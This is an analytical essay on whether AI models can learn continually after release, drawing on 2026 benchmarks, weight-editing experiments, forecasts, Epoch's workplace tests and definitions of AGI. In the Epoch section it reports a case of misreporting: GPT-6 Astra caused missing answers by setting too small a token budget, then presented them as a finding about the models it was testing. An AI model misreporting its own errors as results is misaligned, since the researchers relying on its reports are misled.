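Every test condition used the same weights. Keeping the reasoning raised Astra's score more than any increase in effort did, and even the version that did no extended reasoning came close to a perfect score when the reasoning was kept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

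Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games without this method and 95.35 percent with it. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers reran games that had gone badly, at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score.

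Here modest tweaks did nearly everything optimists say they can. Scores under the standard setup also improved between July and September, which shows that newer models learned faster, although a new model usually brings new data and training as well as any increase in size. Faisal reports that by December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent, with its reasoning kept, on a benchmark whose creators had called it the only unsaturated test of its kind in March.

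Astra developed a private shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves had to come next. In a separate trial where ARC Prize let it run code, it built small libraries for particular games. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. This is a kind of cumulative learning. Astra also needed an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

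But the games are short. People attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. The rules also never change at random, and each game has a definite end. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a frozen model can learn as efficiently as a person over about ten minutes of human play, but not whether it can do so over a week or a year.

### Learning across a series of tasks

Several 2026 benchmarks cover longer stretches of work. The most useful ones run the same system with and without its memory of earlier tasks, because a strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them.

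*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The columns have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

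The benchmark measures the share of the possible improvement that memory brings:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system had a gain of about 25 percent. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would have this gain, because it gets 15 of the 60 points it had been missing. The table gives the average gains of five models with two kinds of memory.

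| Model | Full record of earlier work in context | Notes the model writes for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

These results give no sign that learning from experience improves automatically as models get stronger, which is a problem for the view that scale will solve continual learning. Opus and Pro are the more powerful lines in their families, yet they gained less from experience than Sonnet and Flash. A higher starting level doesn't by itself explain the smaller gains, because their scores with memory were also lower. This is only rough evidence, since the companies don't publish the models' sizes and the difference between the two Claude models is within the margin of error.

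Elaborate memory didn't help much either. Keeping the full record usually worked better than having the model summarise it, and the most expensive memory system gained only 8.6 percent. Agents often stuck to a mistaken early belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4's gains came mostly from repeated exposure to one version of a task, and it did worse when the version changed. But Claude Code achieved 65.1 percent of the possible improvement in forecasting sales, so there was some real learning that the average doesn't show. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

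Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents a series of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. They compared agents that kept their files and history with agents that started afresh. They mainly measured an agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole time allowed. In a 30-minute run, an agent that goes from 0 to 80 points at ten minutes and stays there averages 53, while one that takes 20 minutes averages 27, although both finish with the same score.

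By this measure, memory helped all five agents, by between 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Kimi K3. Mostly, it helped them improve faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and three of the five agents no longer benefited from memory. Opus 5 finished slightly worse with memory than without it.

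Speed is valuable, and much of an experienced employee's usefulness comes from not having to work everything out again. But Patel's editors got better as well as faster. The smaller gains are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for only one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gain in this measure varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain of 6.1.

The researchers also gave agents lessons from earlier tasks, and compared the right lessons with shuffled ones and with none. The right lessons changed how agents began and what they tried, but didn't reliably improve the final result. So the agents had trouble using lessons as well as remembering them.

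*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a fault, writes a repair, gets security approval for it, and drafts a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of all assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7 percent when it could retry after feedback on a failure. It finished all five assignments in 23 percent of tasks.

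The stronger models generally scored higher, but they didn't always make better use of feedback. A second attempt raised Sonnet 5's score by 13.2 points and Opus 5's by 5.5. The software around the model also made a large difference. With the same feedback, six models averaged 28.2 percent in one agent program and 16.8 percent in another. As with ARC-AGI-3, changing how a model handles its own history can affect results as much as changing the model.

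The scores don't measure learning alone. The exam had no version in which agents lost their memory between tasks, so it is unclear how much the memory contributed. The grading is also strict, because an agent must meet all of the roughly 27 requirements in each assignment. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9 percent of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, perfect work would pass only about 43 percent of the time. Opus 5 passed 86 percent of first assignments with feedback, so the errors are evidently not independent, but they could still account for some of the failures.

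The main results of all three benchmarks compare AI systems with one another, so they don't show how much a person would have improved. They also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. The tasks are still short compared with a job. Opus 5 spent about 59 hours on the whole exam with feedback, roughly a week and a half of full-time work, but that time was split among 120 unrelated tasks.

### Changing the weights after release

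Experiments that change a model's weights after release are fewer and smaller. In February 2026, Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a method for turning a document directly into an adapter. A language model with the adapter can answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. In one test, the model almost always found a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as its window. The method makes it much quicker to put information into weights, but the tests measured recall of documents, and an assistant that remembers every document may still not get better at its job.

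*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* comes closer to a model improving itself. A 27-billion-parameter model received its own graded answers and could read its weights, write new values into them and test the result. It gained 6.6 points in mathematics.

The model had often failed because it ran out of space. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. Its best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in every layer of one type, after which it ran out of space less often. The model doesn't appear to have learned any new mathematics. The edit was a useful repair, but it falls far short of learning what a client wants.

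The researchers argue that the ability emerges with scale. The version with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves. The largest, with 27 billion, compared its internal activity on successful and failed answers and used the difference to choose an edit. This evidence is suggestive but comes from very few sessions. Under the same conditions as the smaller versions, the largest model did not improve itself either. It tried an edit, found that the results weren't good enough, and withdrew it. It succeeded only in later sessions that either had shorter answers, which left time for more tests, or added a check before submission.

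Size may therefore have helped the model most in judging its own work, which continual learning requires. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The researchers leave it to future work to have an edited model edit itself again, which would test whether such improvements accumulate or start to damage one another.

Among commercial products, Cursor's coding model is the clearest case of learning from live use. It shows that a company can update a model often without ruining it, at least for work that is fairly easy to test. It provides little evidence about scale, because Cursor relied on careful rewards and testing.

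### How the predictions stand

Most forecasts about continual learning have not yet come due.

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas: solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Very likely wrong |
| Patel, December 2025: a company will release something it calls continual learning in 2026 | Cursor comes close, but calls its method real-time reinforcement learning |
| Amodei, February 2026: a good chance of a solution within one or two years | Open until February 2028 |
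| Kokotajlo, 2025: even odds by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032 | Open |

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", but it is hard to find a reasonable meaning that fits the evidence. Agents with memory work faster without reliably producing better results, and the best system failed more than half of the assignments in an exam made for this purpose. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used, but changes to the weights after release as still under research. The newest models might do better on these benchmarks than the ones tested, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, but that would be a solution only for tasks lasting hours or days.

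Amodei's forecast has more support. He said in August 2025 that the problem was not as difficult as it seemed, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to perfect in under nine months. The models' weights stayed frozen and the gains came mostly from better handling of context, which is the route he had described. The weak gains on *Continual Learning Bench* are evidence against his forecast, though they come from models that were already several generations old by December.

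None of these experiments tested the example Amodei and Patel discussed, an AI video editor that has worked with Patel for six months. A six-month trial would have to begin by August 2027 to finish within Amodei's two-year timeframe.

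## Whether AGI needs continual learning at all

Models sometimes get past a barrier without gaining the ability critics said they lacked. For example, models learned slowly, and developers made up for it by training them on more text. Models might likewise not need continual learning if they start a job already knowing most of what it requires and can read the rest.

### Amodei's case and the coding agents

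Amodei made this case to Patel in February 2026. He said a pretrained model knew more than he did about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters, and that the breadth of what models learn in training might alone make them better than people at everything. For anything particular to a job, a model can use its context window, where a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei compared learning within the window to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term".

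Patel asked, as he had in his December 2025 essay, why companies were paying for practice environments where models learn to use Slack or a web browser. Amodei answered that developers train a model on many tasks so that it will generalize to others, as GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the web. He said developers don't aim to cover every skill.

His main evidence was coding agents. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and he said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that it was unfamiliar with their codebase or hadn't worked at the company for a year. A new employee might need six months to understand a codebase, but "the model just did it in the context".

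Patel replied that software is unusual because the codebase acts as "an external scaffold of memory". He didn't know how many other jobs have one, and he thought the scaffold explained why AI had progressed so fast in coding. Amodei took this as support for his own view. He reasoned that if reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would have learned on the job, the model doesn't need to learn on the job.

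Amodei's logic is sound, but only where the knowledge is written down. At 250 words a minute, a person can read a million words in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks, so reading accounts for little of the new employee's six months. She also has to work out how the parts fit together and reread what she has forgotten, both of which a model can do quickly. But she spends some of the time finding out things that nobody wrote down, and a large context window doesn't help with those. Even a codebase has such gaps. Claude Code undid an optimisation that Patel had worked hard for because its summary left out the reason for the optimisation.

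Patel and Amodei also disagreed about how much coding agents were helping. Patel cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20 percent less done. The developers were working on code they already knew well, where an assistant without their experience has least to add. Amodei said the benefit at Anthropic was unambiguous, and estimated that coding models sped up its work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from 5 percent six months earlier. Both figures are for older models that newer ones have since surpassed.

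Amodei gave 90 percent odds that AI would become a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He split the remaining 10 percent between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the chance that models never fully master work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. He did not list failure to solve continual learning as a separate reason for doubt.

### Which parts of a job people can write down

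Patel offered his video editors as a counterexample, because they spend months learning what he and his audience like. By then he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips from a transcript, up from the five he had given them for his podcasting tasks in June 2025. But he still hired people, because he had no way to help a model get better at the job.

Amodei said an AI could do it by using a computer to watch Patel's earlier interviews, read what people said about them on Twitter, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought the main obstacle was that models were not yet reliable enough at using a computer. Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months.

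This would replace months of experience with a few hours of research, and it might work well for Patel's podcast. But the history of edits exists only because human editors had already learned the job. An AI editor for a new podcast would have no such record, so it would have to try things and remember the results.

Some failures that seem to come from an AI's lack of experience come only from missing information. In Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, a researcher lists emails he received and explains why AI couldn't have answered them. For one about a possible job, the AI didn't know his schedule or whether he was interested. For another, it didn't know what he and the sender had discussed earlier. The AI could get most of this information from his calendar, a record of the conversation and one question to him. To answer requests for career advice, it needed a sense of what working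 at Epoch is like, which would be harder to supply.

Consider someone who manages 200 rented flats. After a year she is much better at the job than when she started, for several reasons.

| What she has learned | Is there a record? | What a model with frozen weights could do |
|---|---|---|
| What each lease allows | Yes | Read the leases |
| Which plumber fixes things the first time | Scattered through invoices and complaints | Search the records and work it out |
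| The owner wants three quotes, except in an emergency | No, but he could explain it | Ask him and keep a note |
| When "a bit of damp" means a serious leak | Only in past cases and how they ended | Try to infer it from the cases |
| How to keep the tenants' trust | Partly, in what she has promised them | Keep track of promises and honour them |

Her records would not all fit in the context window. If she handles 60 emails a day at 300 tokens each, a working year's worth comes to about 4.5 million tokens. The model would have to search them or rely on summaries, but that is mostly an engineering problem.

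The damp is the hardest item. She may be unable to explain how she can tell, in which case nobody can write down a rule and a model would have to find the pattern in old cases. *CL-bench* showed that models were still poor at discovering rules from data in late 2025. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test based on real occupations. Models did well when they were given the brief and the data, but seemed to do less well in occupations where people build up connections over time or have to guess what a client really wants.

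Amodei's route therefore looks strong for most of the property manager's knowledge and uncertain for the rest. How much the uncertain part matters depends on the job. A manager who knows every lease by heart can still do a lot of damage if she misjudges one leak in 20.

### Lambert and the aeroplane

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his 2025 reply to Patel's essay, that Patel is asking for the wrong thing. He objects to "the dream of making the LLMs we're building today look more like humans". He compares Patel's view to the complaint that language models can't reason because they don't reason as people do. He thinks they do reason, in their own way, and will also learn continually in their own way.

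Lambert wrote that the AI industry is trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible, and is no longer trying to build a bird. The comparison supports very well the modest point that engineers can achieve a result without copying how nature does it. So the fact that people learn by changing their brains doesn't show that AI has to change its weights.

But the comparison works because everyone agrees on what a 737 is for. It carries passengers a long way quickly, and it doesn't need to land on a branch or find its own food to do that. It does need runways, fuel and maintenance crews, which a bird doesn't. An AI that can't learn on the job may also depend on people, to keep its notes in order and tell it what has changed. That is fine if the aim is to help workers, and Lambert says human labour may not be what we want to build. But Patel wants to know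 when AI can replace a whole worker, and for that purpose, needing those people counts against it.

Lambert also makes two claims that need different evidence. He says that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the course of AI progress, so the barrier can be bypassed. He also predicts that the barrier will fall because continued scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He expected models' grasp of context to start to seem magical within 18 months, a period that is nearly over. Models have since become far better at using context, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, but they still gained only modestly from experience in the benchmarks of learning across tasks.

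### What went wrong in Epoch's tests

The best recent evidence about ordinary office work comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work. In a first attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people there had done. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected AI to manage such tasks by the end of the decade.

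A larger test followed in October 2026, with 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They warned that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the work, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

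The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra about 65 percent. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

Continual learning would probably fix some of the failures. In October, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information. A junior designer might make the same mistake in her first week, but she would remember an editor's correction. Models also struggled to pick out the most important findings. This depends partly on knowing what an organisation and its readers care about, which people often learn when editors send back their drafts.

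Other failures have little to do with memory. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A competent researcher should catch that mistake on her first day. The models tested in November also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. These are weaknesses in how they work on any problem, familiar or not.

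The models preferred their own output to better work by people, a failure that would make lasting learning harder. An agent that can't tell which of two drafts is better will save the wrong lessons, and keeping them permanently would make things worse. Continual learning may therefore not be much use until models have better judgment, at least in work where nobody checks every result.

The two rounds also show that new releases can substitute for learning on the job. If the rounds' scores are comparable, Claude gained 17 points between October and November because Anthropic released a new version, not because the old one learned anything at Epoch. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor, so upgrades don't reliably help. But an employer may not mind that a model never improves on the job if a better one arrives every few months. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making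 task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Such upgrades are also improving AI at many other kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks. It found steady improvement across a wide range of tasks and few sudden jumps in narrow areas. The study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so its results are weaker evidence about the parts of a job that depend on unwritten knowledge.

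Neither study tested whether an agent improves over several weeks in the same workplace. There is little published field evidence on this, although many companies now use agents that keep notes. Epoch could get some by correcting one agent's work for two months, as it would a new employee's, and then comparing the agent with a fresh copy. If the experienced agent did no better, either its notes lacked what it needed or it couldn't use them.

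### Leaving it out on purpose

Amodei has also suggested that AI might be safer without continual learning. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted it was necessary, though he added that nobody knew yet. They were discussing international treaties, and he said countries might agree to pursue one path in AI development and avoid another. He was sceptical that this would work, but thought the idea at least didn't seem "dead on arrival".

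Banning continual learning is attractive because safety tests would not go out of date. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects models that learn from use to break down the division between training and deployment on which current safety rules rely. A ban would need a defined scope, though, because an agent's notes can also change how it behaves.

Whether companies would accept such a ban depends on how much they would lose by it. If models with frozen weights can do nearly all valuable work, companies would lose little by giving up continual learning. If these models can't, the first company to break the agreement could sell something its rivals don't have. Customers might also find it hard to switch once an AI had spent a year learning how their business works.

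### How the definition of AGI affects the answer

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that makes continual learning necessary. *A Definition of AGI* describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, based on a well-established psychological theory, and gives each a weight of 10 percent. One of these is long-term memory storage, which it defines as the capability to continually learn new information.

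GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that both scored zero on all three parts of memory storage, which are learning associations, remembering meaning and remembering exact content. Newer models would presumably do better on many of the other abilities. But if the tests don't allow stored notes, a model with frozen weights will always score zero on memory storage.

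Such a model could still score 90 percent by being perfect at everything else. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with no ability to retain new information can "really be called generally intelligent", and objects that equal weights hide the problem. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Nine scores of 100 and one of zero then give a total of zero instead of 90. Adding a small amount of lasting memory, enough to raise the zero to 10, would increase the geometric mean to 79 but the ordinary average by only one point.

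*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory is independent of AI, but that someone still had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests and what counts as passing. It also notes that people who say AGI has already arrived often compare AI to a well-educated adult. The systems of 2025 fail that comparison under this definition, which requires them to match the adult across the whole range of abilities.

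If AGI is defined by economic output, whether it needs continual learning is an empirical question. Patel's standard is the full automation of 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, with no mention of learning. If models with frozen weights could do those jobs, he would have to accept that AGI had arrived without continual learning. He predicts that they can't, but the evidence could show that he is wrong.

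In the Remote Labor Index, one such economic measure, human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with what a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects where the AI did at least as well rose from 2.5 percent at the benchmark's launch to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. Better software around the models contributed to the increase.

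Freelance projects should suit a model that can't learn on the job, because a freelancer often has a new client and works from a written brief. Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six, so it lacked something other than knowledge of the client. Patel's side can answer that the professionals had practised their trade for years, and that models may lack skills that only such practice can build. But models would lack those skills from their first day on the job, and developers can try to fix that by training them better before release.
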